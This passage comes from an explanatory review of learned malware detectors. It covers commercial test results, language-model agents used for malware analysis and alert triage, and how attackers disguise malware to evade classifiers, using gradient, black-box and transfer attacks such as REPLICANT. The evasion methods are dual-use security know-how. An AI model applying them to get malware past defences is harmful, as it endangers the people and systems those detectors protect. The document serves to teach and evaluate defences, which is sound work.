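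Lyon and colleagues then trained the models on earlier months and tested them on later ones. Performance fell as new kinds of attack appeared, and the random forest held up best. They show the monthly scores only in a chart, and they had already used the whole dataset to choose the models' settings, so the later months weren't entirely new. The experiment is good evidence that these models need retraining, but the traffic is at least seven years old, so it's a poor guide to how much a detector on a home router would miss in 2026.

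Some malware datasets may be too easy. In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) found that very simple models, including one that relies on a single rule, did about as well as far more complex ones on several datasets. A high score on such a dataset is weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere.

### Commercial products

In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2022) at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested four commercial detectors on 3,536 files, 2,554 of them malicious. They agreed not to name the vendors. Two detectors ran on individual computers, one using signatures and the other a learned model. The other two used learned models to examine files crossing the network, and one of these ran each file in a sandbox.

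The researchers took most of the malware from a public archive and made 403 new Windows programs that had never been on the internet. The table gives detection rates for all the malware, for 800 ordinary malicious Windows programs and for the 403 new ones.

| Tool | All malware | Ordinary Windows malware | New Windows malware | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, on the computer | 34% | 37% | 3.5% | 100% |
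| Learned model, on the computer | 34% | 82% | 49% | 97% |
| Learned model, on the network, no sandbox | 55% | 76% | 40% | 96% |
| Learned model, on the network, with sandbox | 54% | 70% | 55% | 99.5% |

Even combined, the four tools missed 37% of the malware. The results on new programs are the best evidence for learned models, which caught at least ten times as many of these programs as signatures did, but the best tool still missed 45% of them.

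The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of files. The learned model on the computer detected no malicious Office documents, PDFs or Java files, which made up 44% of the malware. None of the tools caught any of the 199 polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. An organisation that receives few such files would have a much lower miss rate than the overall one.

The precision figures are inflated because 72% of the test files were malicious. The network tool without a sandbox had 96% precision, yet the published figures imply that it flagged about 63 of the 200 harmless 32-bit Windows programs. Bridges and colleagues deliberately included some harmless programs that detectors tend to misjudge. They also note that the tools had no connection to their vendors' cloud services, which probably increased the number of misses. The sandbox tool took an average of 17 minutes to raise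 an alarm, by which time malware could have done its damage.

Products did far better in a test by an independent laboratory. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covered 20 consumer products and 10,000 malicious files on Windows 11 in March 2026. The testers first scanned each file without running it, both offline and online. They then ran the files that a product had not detected, and counted a miss if the product failed to prevent or undo all the changes the malware made.

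On average, the products missed 8.8% of the files when scanning offline and 3.2% when scanning online. After the testers ran the remaining files, the average miss rate fell to 0.21%, ranging from 0.02% for the best products to 0.91% for the worst. Monitoring programs as they ran therefore stopped more than 90% of the files that the online scans had missed.

False alarms ranged from 2 to 54, and the product with the most false alarms also missed 83 malicious files, the second-highest number. AV-Comparatives doesn't state how many harmless files it used, so the false alarm counts can't be turned into rates. The 20 products use only 13 different detection engines, because ten of them share three, so their results aren't all independent.

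The gap between 0.21% and the Oak Ridge results has several causes. AV-Comparatives chose recent malware that was already common among users, and it stopped collecting about a month before the test, so vendors had time to catch up. The products could also use their cloud services and monitor programs as they ran. The testers narrowed the gap slightly by removing some files that every product had caught, which raised the miss rates.

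Bridges and colleagues had criticised commercial tests of this kind as so easy that they don't distinguish good products from bad ones. The criticism still partly applies, since 14 of the 20 products in the 2026 test blocked at least 99.9% of the malware. The test is a reasonable guide to how well a home computer is protected against common malware. For new or rare malware, the Oak Ridge results and the *EMBER2024* challenge set are more relevant, though the Oak Ridge products are now several years old. Most products in the 2026 and Oak Ridge tests combine several methods, so those tests don't measure the learned model on its own, as *EMBER2024* does.

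### Language models as malware analysts

A language model can use software tools to analyze a program much as a human analyst does. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (August 2025) describes an AI agent that uses decompilers, which turn a finished program back into readable code. The agent examines the program function by function, records the evidence for each finding and then decides whether the program is malware.

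Project Ire detected 83% of the malicious drivers in a public collection of Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware. Of the drivers it flagged, 98% were malicious, and it wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Microsoft also tried it on nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's automated systems could classify. It detected only 26% of the malicious files in that set. Of the files it flagged, 89% were malicious, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones.

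Those rates imply that slightly more than half of the difficult files were malicious, and that Project Ire missed roughly 1,600 of them. This result can't be fairly compared with the 94% from *EMBER2024*, because other systems had already dealt with the easier files. Catching a quarter of the remaining malware saves analysts a lot of work, as long as nobody treats a "benign" verdict as proof of safety. At the same error rates, the 89% precision would fall to about 6% if only 1% of the files were malicious. Newer language models would probably do better.

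A language model's training data may also have included a test file or somebody's analysis of it. Microsoft avoided this in the harder test by using files created after the models' training had ended, but the models may have been trained on the public drivers. To rule out memorisation in a reverse-engineering test, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) had experts write 19 private programs from scratch for *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. The work took more than 5,000 hours.

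Language models can also sort through alarms from other detectors. Canale tested this in a simulation of a large company's network. The models dismissed 90% of the false alarms they were given, but also 31% to 44% of the real attacks. Each of those attacks was missed even though a detector had correctly raised an alarm, as happened at the British Library.

Canale then restricted what the model could dismiss, with fixed rules that sent the most serious alarms straight to human analysts. Using Google's Gemini 4, the whole system found 61% of the attacks in three simulated networks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks that the rules left to it. On three new simulated networks, the system found 57% of the attacks, and the model dismissed four. The system found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it.

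### Why an attacker can do better than the average

In the tests of files, the researchers chose or made the malware first and then ran the detectors on it. Some of that malware was already evasive. Bridges and colleagues disguised one small group of files and checked that a fifth detector, which was not part of the test, did not flag the basic version of the disguise. But nobody changed a file to lower the score that a detector under test had given it.

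A miss rate measured this way is an average over a fixed collection, but an attacker may need only one file to get through. Suppose a detector misses 5% of malware and each new version of a malicious program has an independent 5% chance of passing. An attacker who can check the verdict and try again would need 20 attempts on average. At a miss rate of 0.21%, it would take about 480. Real versions of one program are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, and an attacker who learns from each verdict may need far fewer attempts. AV-Comparatives notes that vendors keep part of their detection in the cloud partly because this makes it harder for malware authors to adapt to new detection rules.

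## How can a harmless-looking change make a detector call malware benign?

A learned detector scores a program using features that tend to differ between malicious and harmless programs. Many of those features have nothing to do with the harm a program does. An attacker can therefore add more of the features common in harmless programs and push the malware's score below the detection threshold without changing what the malware does.

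Researchers first studied this kind of evasion with spam filters. NIST cites two papers from 2004 that showed how to fool filters that add up evidence from the words in an email. In 2013, two groups independently published a systematic method for finding changes that fool a model, and it also works on neural networks.

### An invented detector

Suppose a detector uses four features, each with a weight. It adds up the weights of the features a program has and flags the program if the total is 2 or more.

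| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Raw network access | +2.0 |
| Hard-coded network address | +1.5 |
| Settings window | −1.0 |
| Help text | −0.8 |

A piece of malware with the first two features scores 3.5, so the detector flags it. Its author then adds a settings window and some help text. The score falls to 3.5 − 1.0 − 0.8 = 1.7, and the detector calls the program benign even though it does the same harm as before. Neither addition would have been enough alone, since the window lowers the score only to 2.5 and the help text only to 2.7.

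The negative weights reflect a real pattern in the training data. Malware usually tries to stay out of sight and has little use for a help page, so a program with one is more likely to be harmless. The weights also prevent false alarms. A legitimate network diagnostic tool might have all four features, and it too would score 1.7. But the disguised malware now has the same features as that tool, so no choice of weights or threshold can separate them. A detector without negative weights would catch the malware but also flag the tool.

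Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, studied Drebin, a real detector of this kind for Android that is light enough to run on a phone. Drebin records which of many text strings an app contains, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it mentions. It adds up a learned weight for each string present, plus a constant, and flags the app if the total is zero or more. The invented detector has the same form, with a constant of −2.

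### How gradients show which inputs matter

A real detector may have thousands of features, or take every byte of a file as input, so an attacker needs a way to find the inputs that matter. For a neural network, the attacker can use the gradient, which lists how fast the score would rise if each input increased slightly. The attacker would increase inputs with large negative entries and reduce those with large positive entries. Inputs with entries near zero hardly affect the score.

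For a detector that adds up weights, the gradient is the list of weights. It is the same for every program, so the most effective changes are the same too. Biggio, Corona and colleagues observed this in a detector of malicious PDF documents (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017, the published form of one of the 2013 papers). Their attack kept raising the same feature until it reached its upper limit, then moved on to the feature with the next-largest weight.

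In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Biggio and colleagues work it out for a network with one hidden layer, a set of intermediate units between the inputs and the score. Write *g* for the score, between 0 and 1, and *δ*ₖ for the output of hidden unit *k*. Let *v*ₖᵢ be the weight from input *i* to that unit, and *w*ₖ the weight from the unit to the score. Then

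∂*g*/∂*x*ᵢ = *g*(1 − *g*) × Σₖ *w*ₖ *δ*ₖ(1 − *δ*ₖ) *v*ₖᵢ.

The sum adds up the effects of every route from the input through a hidden unit to the score. Deeper networks have more layers, but the calculation is the same in principle. Ordinary machine-learning software does it automatically because training also uses gradients.

The factor *g*(1 − *g*) can make a network look safer than it is. It falls from 0.25 at a score of 0.5 to about 0.001 at 0.999. This makes the gradient about 250 times weaker, so an attack that only follows the gradient may stall on malware that the network classifies with great confidence. Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the simpler models they tested. They then added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless ones, which gave the attack a direction to follow where the gradient was flat, and it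 succeeded much more often.

That term also separates two ways of getting past a detector. A file can resemble known harmless files, or it can be so unlike known malware that the model has little data to judge it by. Biggio and colleagues illustrate this with a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the term, the attack turned a 3 into an image that barely looked like a 7, although the model reliably classified it as one. With the term, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

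Decision trees, such as the *EMBER2024* baseline, give an attacker no useful gradient to follow because their scores change in jumps. The "gradient" in "gradient-boosted" refers to how the trees are trained. The attacker has to try changes and keep the ones that help, or develop the attack on a different model and then use it on the trees.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Biggio and colleagues express the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation. If *x*⁰ is the feature list of the original malware and *x* that of the altered version, the attacker tries to

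minimise *g*(*x*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*⁰) ≤ *d*_max.

Here *d* measures how much the features have changed, and *d*_max is the most change allowed. Other constraints depend on the type of file. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding content is easy, so Biggio and colleagues also required that no feature fall below its original value.

Attackers minimise the detector's score instead of stopping once it drops below the threshold, because a defender who lowers the threshold slightly can catch malware that barely passed.

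The constraints determine whether an attack exists. If someone attacking the invented detector could add help text but not a settings window, the lowest possible score would be 2.7 and no disguise would work. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) warns that because of such constraints, defenders who want to generate evasive variants of malware for training may not find even one.

### Why a program is harder to alter than a picture

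Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns images, where the attacker's job is simpler than it is with malware. An image model's inputs are the pixel values themselves, and an attacker can adjust each one slightly and independently. Any list of values in the permitted range is a valid image, so an attacker who finds values that fool the model doesn't need to do anything more to produce a working image.

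Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a model takes as input, from the problem space, which contains actual programs. Malware has to run, so an attacker needs a working program. Computing the numbers from a program is easy, but going the other way is often impossible, because many programs can share the same numbers and some lists of numbers match no program. This is called the inverse mapping problem. For example, some of the *EMBER2024* features record how often each byte value occurs. A gradient-based attack might raise one of these shares and leave the rest unchanged, but the shares must add up to 100%, so no file can have the resulting numbers.

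When an attacker makes one change to a program, it usually causes others. For example, adding a settings window requires code to draw it, and that code may depend on a software library. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. They can raise or lower the score, and the attacker generally can't calculate their effect in advance. Suppose the invented detector had a fifth feature, the use of a particular window-drawing library, with a weight of +0.4. The disguised malware would then score 2.1, and the detector would flag it.

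Features are also easier to add than to remove. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding a feature to an Android app means adding the corresponding code, whereas removing one may break something the malware needs. In the invented example, removing the network access would lower the score much further, but the malware might then fail to do its job.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about how programs relate to their features. First, an evasive program can exist only if there is an evasive list of features within the limits on how features can change. Second, if such a list exists, an attacker is sure to succeed if they can make every permitted feature change by altering the program. That second condition roughly holds for images, but rarely for software.

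If defenders can show that no permitted change in the features gets malware past the model, then no altered program will get past it either, provided the permitted changes include everything a real attacker could do. However, an experiment that changes only the feature values may find "evasive malware" that nobody could build.

### Four conditions for a working disguise

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that an altered program has to meet.

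| Condition | What it requires | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker is able to make the change | The attacker can add a window and help text |
| Preserved semantics | The program still behaves as the attacker needs | The malware still does the same harm |
| Plausibility | The program looks realistic to a person who inspects it | The window and text suit the kind of program it pretends to be |
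| Robustness to preprocessing | Automatic clean-up before classification does not undo the change | The detector does not discard windows and text that the program never uses |

The original program is *z*, *T* is a series of changes, and φ turns a program into features. The attacker looks for the *T* that minimises the score *g*(φ(*T*(*z*))) while *T*(*z*) meets all four conditions. The attack works if that score is below the threshold.

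The changes an attacker can make depend on what the attacker has access to as well as on the file format. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, note that some changes require the malware's source code, which a criminal who rents malware from its developer may not have.

Checking that altered malware still behaves like the original is hard. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues count behaviour as preserved if both versions pass a set of tests. The altered malware could still fail in a situation the tests don't cover. Rullo adds that checking often means running each variant in a sandbox, which is slow.

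Pierazzi and colleagues report that one earlier attack on Android detectors broke most of the apps it altered. Another added entries to an app's list of permissions, which a simple check for unused permissions could find and remove. Fooling a detector is therefore stronger evidence of a practical threat when the altered program still works and the changes survive such checks.

McFadden and colleagues raise a related problem with comparing attacks. An attack consists of a set of possible changes and a strategy for choosing among them, and researchers often introduce both at once. A new attack may therefore succeed more often because its set of changes is larger, not because its strategy is better.

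### Why the attacker also has more room

In one respect malware is easier to disguise than an image, because an adversarial image normally has to look unchanged. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for this requirement. A person decides what an image really shows, so an image altered beyond recognition is no longer an example of the same thing. People also often see the image that the model is given, and would notice heavy distortion.

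Neither reason applies to malware. A program is malicious because of what it does, and the victim never looks at its bytes. Malware that still works after an attacker changes a thousand bytes is as good an adversarial example as malware with ten changed bytes. Gimenez and colleagues conclude that the attacker is limited by the types of change available, and that the size of the change hardly matters.

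This undermines defences that assume small changes, as many image defences do. It also affects how researchers measure robustness. The designers of a hardened version of Drebin measured its robustness by counting how many features an attacker must change to evade it. Pierazzi and colleagues found that this count overstated its robustness, because a single change to an app can alter many features, and an attacker may have no reason to limit how many are altered.

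Plausibility seems to conflict with this, since it depends on somebody inspecting the file. People inspect only a small share of files, usually ones that have already raised suspicion. Demontis and colleagues give a better reason for restraint, which is that heavy disguise leaves its own traces. For instance, code that unpacks hidden code can prompt a defender to run the program in a sandbox. An attacker can therefore make large changes, provided they don't look like an attempt to hide something.

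### What the attacker knows

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge in terms of four things: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained model's internal values, such as its weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four. Such an attacker can read the invented detector's weights and calculate the score of 1.7 without testing any files.

Few attackers know this much about a commercial product, but Nasr and colleagues had white-box access to a model used in Gmail's malware scanning because Google had published it. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. McFadden and colleagues add that a defender hardening their own model already has full access to it. A defence that works only while its details are secret may fail once they leak.

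In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but can submit files and see the results. If the results include scores, the attacker can measure the effect of each change. Adding a settings window to the malware lowers the invented detector's score from 3.5 to 2.5, so that feature's weight must be −1. For a neural network, the attacker can estimate the gradient from many small trials of this kind.

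If the detector returns only a verdict, each trial reveals much less. Adding the window or the help text alone still gives "malware", so the attacker can't tell that either change helped. Only adding both changes the verdict. With 20 possible additions there are 190 pairs to try, and a disguise that needs more than two additions could take far longer to find by blind search. Better methods explore the boundary between the two verdicts, and NIST reports that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure covers classifiers in general, though, and many malware detectors would be harder to query because each trial needs a working program.

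NIST uses "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge, such as those who know the features but not the trained model. Such attackers can still evade a detector. In one test, Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the features and the type of model but had neither the model nor its training data. The attacker used the target's verdicts to label 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and trained a substitute model on them. Attacks developed on the substitute were only slightly less successful against the target than white-box attacks.

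This reuse is called transfer, and it lets an attacker do most of the work without contacting the target. Suppose a second vendor trains a detector with the same four features and the same threshold of 2, but with weights of +1.8, +1.6, −0.7 and −0.9. The original malware scores 3.4 and the disguised version 1.8, so the disguise works on this detector too. If the settings window's weight were −0.4 instead of −0.7, the disguised version would score 2.1 and the transfer would fail.

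An attacker can also combine these approaches. McFadden and colleagues trained a program on a substitute model to choose which changes to make and when to submit the result to the target detector, which returned only verdicts.

### Why models learn features that attackers can change

Training rewards a model for using any feature that helps it separate malicious from harmless files in the training data, even if an attacker could easily change that feature. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this is a main cause of adversarial examples. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed. A feature that is useful but not robust predicts well on unaltered files but can fail on files an attacker has changed.

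The settings window shows how this works. Let *y* be +1 for malware and −1 for a harmless program, and let *f* be +1 if a program has no settings window and −1 if it has one. The average of *y* × *f* then measures how useful the feature is. Suppose half the programs are malicious, and 10% of malicious programs and 60% of harmless ones have a settings window. The average is 0.8 over the malicious programs and 0.2 over the harmless ones, or 0.5 overall. If every malware author adds a window, the average over the malicious programs falls to −1 and the overall average to −0.4. The lack of a window now indicates a harmless program, so a model that still treats it as a sign of malware does worse than one that ignores the feature.

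Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation on images. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary model put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. Nearly every image looked mislabelled to a person, yet a new model trained only on these images classified unaltered images well. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the label. This also helps explain transfer, because models trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same patterns. Malware detectors may be especially prone to transfer, since many developers take their labels from the same antivirus verdicts.

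Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular trained model. A defender might remove a blind spot by retraining, but a model retrained on similar data will probably learn the same non-robust features again.

Security data contains many misleading patterns. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) traces some of them to how researchers collect samples and to outside factors that happen to differ between malicious and harmless files. In Canale's test, MalConv's errors on harmless programs built with an unfamiliar Microsoft toolset probably came from such a pattern.

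Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, measured how much MalConv and another neural network that reads raw bytes rely on irrelevant parts of a file. They estimated each byte's contribution to the score with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a path from an empty file to the real one. The program's code accounted for only about half of the total. Padding left by the compiler has no effect on what a program does, but it accounted for 26% of the total in MalConv and 41% in the other network for harmless files, and 9% and 11% for malicious ones.

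Neither network based its verdicts on the code alone, but the exact shares may not hold elsewhere, because the study used only 420 files and took all the harmless ones from a single Windows installation. Larger regions of a file also tend to receive a larger share.

An attacker who writes or repackages malware controls much of what such models use. Gimenez and colleagues judge that attackers can alter almost every static feature at least partly. When the team hand-picked features that would be hard to change without the source code, it ended up with 40, compared with 2,568 in *EMBER2024*. What the malware does is harder to change, because ransomware, for example, must still encrypt files to be useful to the attacker. But Rullo points out that malware can achieve the same goal in a different way, so a detector that has learned one way of encrypting files may not recognise another.

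## How strong is the laboratory evidence that detectors can be fooled?

Researchers have fooled all the main types of learned malware detector in the laboratory, sometimes with every file they tried. These experiments leave little doubt that the models are fragile, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker could get working malware past a commercial product. In many of them, researchers altered only the numbers a model reads, used small collections of files, or attacked detectors that already missed much of the malware.

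### The first attacks on neural detectors

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF documents. In 2017, Grosse and colleagues attacked a neural network that detected Android malware. The network classified 63% of the malware as benign, according to *A Deep Learning-based Fine-grained Hierarchical Learning Approach for Robust Malware Classification* (Abusnaina, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2020). But McFadden and colleagues point out that this attack changed the features directly, so the altered features may not match any real app.

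In 2018, Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked a neural network that detects malicious Windows programs without running them. The same year, Rosenberg and colleagues attacked detectors that record which system functions a program calls as it runs, and built a tool for altering the malware itself. However, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) note in *Tarallo* that Rosenberg's team judged success only on altered lists of calls, not on what the altered malware did when it ran.

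### A neural detector for connected devices

Abusnaina, Khormali and colleagues (*Examining Adversarial Learning against Graph-based IoT Malware Detection Systems*, 2019) trained a neural network on 2,281 malicious and 276 harmless programs for connected devices. The network used each program's control-flow graph, a map of the routes execution can take through the code. Each node is a block of instructions that always run in sequence, and each link is a possible jump from one block to another. The researchers summarised each graph in 23 features: the number of nodes, the number and density of links, and 20 statistics about path lengths and how central the nodes are.

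They first applied six standard attacks to these 23 numbers. Four of the attacks fooled the network every time. A fifth succeeded 99.80% of the time while changing only four of the numbers on average, and the sixth succeeded 86.39% of the time.

These attacks run into the inverse mapping problem, because the features depend on one another. If a graph has *V* nodes and *E* links, then

density = *E* / (*V* × (*V* − 1)).

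A program with 10 nodes and 18 links must have a density of 0.2. If an attack raises the density to 0.3 without changing the number of nodes or links, no program can match the result. The researchers checked that each feature stayed within its normal range, but this doesn't rule out impossible combinations. They acknowledge that these attacks may not produce working programs.

The longer version of the paper, *Adversarial Learning Attacks on Graph-based IoT Malware Detection Systems*, gives results for eight attacks. The two that the short version leaves out succeeded only 25.84% and 28.80% of the time. A researcher who tried only those two might have concluded that the network was fairly robust.

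The second part of the study was more realistic. The researchers combined each malicious program with a harmless one, using a method designed to leave the malware's behaviour unchanged, and then computed the features from the combined program. They report that the share of malware classified as benign rose from 7.67% to 95.48% and then 100% as they used larger harmless programs. But each figure comes from a single harmless program. The longer version adds nine more harmless programs, in three groups of equal size, and their results don't follow the same pattern.

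| Nodes in the added graph | Harmless programs tried | Malware classified as benign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.67% |
| 8 | 3 | 13.1% to 13.7% |
| 24 | 1 | 95.48% |
| 33 | 3 | 57.5% to 95.7% |
| 63 | 3 | 8.4% to 22.8% |
| 455 | 1 | 100% |

Programs with 63 nodes were far worse at disguising malware than one with 24. Abusnaina and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on how confidently the network classifies the added program as benign. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of success, but this doesn't help the defender much, because an attacker can try several harmless programs and keep the best. One of the twelve disguised every piece of malware in the collection.

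### What the detector missed before the attack

To judge these results, we need to know how much malware the network missed without any attack. Abusnaina and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.13%, a "false negative rate" of 11.26% and a "false positive rate" of 1.55%. On the usual definitions, the false negative rate is the share of malware the network missed, but then these three numbers can't all be right, because 89% of the collection is malware.

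If the network missed 11.26% of the 2,281 malicious programs and raised false alarms on 1.55% of the 276 harmless ones, it made about 257 misses and 4 false alarms. That is 261 errors in 2,557 files, or an accuracy of 89.8%. If the two rates are swapped, it missed about 35 malicious programs and raised about 31 false alarms, and its accuracy was 97.4%, close to the reported figure. The small remaining gap could arise if the test files included a slightly higher share of harmless programs than the whole collection did.

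Two other details support the swapped reading. The researchers attribute the high rate to class imbalance, and a network trained on eight times as much malware as harmless software will usually make more mistakes on the harmless software. With the smallest program added, the network classified only 7.67% of the malware as benign. If it had already missed 11.26% without the added program, the addition would have made the malware easier to detect.

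The longer version repeats the same rates and doesn't resolve the problem. The results in the group's 2020 paper fit the usual definition of the false negative rate, which is the share of malicious files that the model misses. The paper, however, defines it as the share of harmless files that the model gets wrong. One of the paper's networks has an accuracy of 98.96%, which matches 10 misses among 1,133 malicious test files and 8 false alarms among 600 harmless ones. This arithmetic is more reliable than the printed definition.

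The 2019 network probably missed about 1.55% of unaltered malware and flagged about 11% of harmless programs. That false-alarm rate would be unacceptable in a product. To lower it, a vendor would have to raise the threshold, which would make the malware even easier to disguise.

### How far the connected-device result goes

The collection was small, and its 276 harmless programs all came from router firmware published by one project, OpenWrt. Some of the malware was packed, meaning its author had compressed or encrypted the code, which changes the control-flow graph. The network may therefore have learned partly to tell packed files from OpenWrt's files. Abusnaina and colleagues left testing unpacked malware to future work.

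They also state that every combined program still works, but they report no test runs. The claim is plausible, since the method is designed to run only the malware's part of the combined program. But this design may fail Pierazzi and colleagues' fourth condition, which requires a disguise to survive automatic clean-up. A detector that discarded unused code might remove the disguise.

The 2020 follow-up fixed some of these weaknesses. It used 8,670 programs, including 3,000 harmless ones compiled from public source code, and attacked only malware that the networks had not trained on. Harmless programs disguised 50.57% of this malware from one of the two networks when they had 10 nodes, 99.64% when they had 23, and 100% when they had 1,075. A refined method disguised all of the malware from both networks while adding fewer than seven nodes on average. The original result was therefore not just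 due to the small collection of programs. However, both studies used the same 23 features, and a detector that used other properties of the file might not be fooled.

### Seven Android detectors and twenty tries

McFadden and colleagues ran a much larger test in August 2026. Their attack, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The researchers used 224,965 Android apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2024, of which about 10% were malicious. They attacked seven types of detector, including linear models, a random forest and several neural networks. Each type came in three versions, with 379, 10,000 or 11,912 features.

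In this black-box attack, the attacker sees only the target detector's verdicts. The attacker practises on a substitute detector trained on other apps, then has up to twenty tries to get each malicious app past the target. Every change to a malicious app adds code taken from harmless apps.

McFadden and colleagues tested ten attacks on 1,764 pairings of substitute and target. Each side of a pairing could be any of seven types of detector, with one of three feature sets and one of two training years. They ran each attack on every pairing ten times for each of two versions of the dataset, a total of 352,800 attack evaluations. Tests of hardened detectors bring the total to 379,680. Each evaluation covers a whole set of malicious apps.

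Averaged over all 1,764 pairings, REPLICANT got 78.8% of the malware past the target and used 7.4 tries per app. The best of three earlier Android attacks got 65.2% past it. The comparison is fairer than most because all the attacks had the same limits on what they could learn from the target, and nearly all used the same set of possible changes.

A version of REPLICANT that chose its changes at random still succeeded 59.4% of the time, so most of REPLICANT's success came from having a good set of changes and twenty tries. The learned strategy added about 19 percentage points. Two of the three earlier attacks did about as well as random choice or slightly worse. They were designed to use the target's scores but here had to rely on the substitute's.

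The test also shows that a weak attack can make a detector look strong. When the substitute and target were of the same type, the three earlier attacks evaded one of the seven detectors only 14.5% to 34.0% of the time, while REPLICANT evaded it 90.2% of the time. In the same setting, REPLICANT evaded the hardened version of Drebin 98.2% of the time.

### Why a strategy transfers better than a file

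McFadden and colleagues compared two ways of using what the attacker had learned from the substitute. The attacker could create files that fooled the substitute and send them to the target, or apply the learned strategy to the target and respond to its verdicts.

| How the substitute differs from the target | Success of the learned strategy | Success of files made for the substitute |
|---|---|---|
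| Different training apps only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Different type of model | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Different features | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Different model, features and training year | 73.0% | 41.3% |
| Average over all pairings | 78.8% | 43.3% |

The invented detector from the previous section helps explain the gap. In that example, a disguise that worked on one vendor's detector failed on another that gave the settings window less weight. Someone who has only the finished file can't adjust it, but an attacker with a strategy can see that the detector still labels the file as malware, add another feature common in harmless programs, and try again.

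The strategy also depends less on the exact position of the substitute's threshold. It was trained to pick additions that tend to make malware look harmless, and these often work against another model trained on similar apps. They work less well when the target uses different features, because it may not record some of the changes.

The comparison is somewhat unequal because each finished file was tried only once, while the strategy was allowed up to twenty tries. On average, the strategy needed up to three tries to do better than the finished files. Much of its advantage therefore comes from repeated tries, and a detector could reduce that advantage by limiting or identifying repeated submissions.

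REPLICANT's results also depend on calculated features. McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance how each piece of added code would change an app's features, then used these effects to score the altered apps. This is much more realistic than setting features freely, because every change corresponds to real code and the researchers excluded combinations they knew would conflict. But it isn't the same as building each altered app, running it and checking that it still does harm. They also describe their success rates as relative to this set of changes and this dataset, so a different set of changes could do better or worse.

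### When random changes do better

Other research suggests that training an attack against one detector can make it less effective against others. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reviews several programs that generate evasive Windows malware. One used reinforcement learning against a decision-tree model trained on an older *EMBER* dataset and evaded that model 53.84% of the time. It evaded MalConv 11.41% of the time and commercial antivirus products on VirusTotal an average of 2.31% of the time. A version that made random changes evaded the same commercial products 11.65% of the time, about five times as often.

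In an earlier study with a similar result, the learned attack was only about two percentage points better than random changes against the detector it had trained on. The researchers also uploaded altered malware to VirusTotal. On one collection, the median number of products that flagged a file fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 after the learned attack, but to 16 after random changes.

This is probably because these attacks learned to exploit the weaknesses of a single model. The changes they make don't help against a product that lacks those weaknesses, whereas random changes aren't tailored to any one model. Products also combine learned models with signatures and other checks, so a file can fool the model and still be caught.

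REPLICANT avoided this problem partly because it could respond to the target's verdicts. Its targets were also closely related to its substitutes. All were trained on the same collection of Google Play apps, with labels from the same antivirus verdicts. Their feature sets overlap, and the smallest is a subset of Drebin's. The 78.8% therefore shows that a strategy can transfer between academic Android detectors, but it doesn't predict how often the attack would evade a commercial product.

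Defenders also cannot rely on attacks transferring poorly from one detector to another. Košťál and Jureček describe a more recent attack that reportedly evaded two highly rated commercial products 92.63% and 98.52% of the time.

### Detectors that watch behaviour

Most of this evidence concerns detectors that examine a file without running it, but Digregorio and colleagues found that attackers can also disguise what malware does when it runs. They attacked neural networks that read the sequence of system functions a Windows program calls as it runs. Their method adds harmless calls and leaves the original ones in place.

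They first altered only the recorded lists of calls. When they could add up to 20% more calls, they fooled one detector on 97% to 98% of the malware it had previously caught. Adding calls at random worked about 27% of the time under the same limit, and 70% to 72% of the time when they could add up to 70% more calls. This detector was therefore vulnerable even to an attacker who knew nothing about the model, if the attacker could add enough calls.

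They then altered the malware itself and ran it in a sandbox. This was harder because the calls malware makes can vary between runs, depending on timing, the state of the network and choices built into the malware, so changes planned for one run may not work in the next. The researchers ran each altered program five times and counted how many runs fooled the detector.

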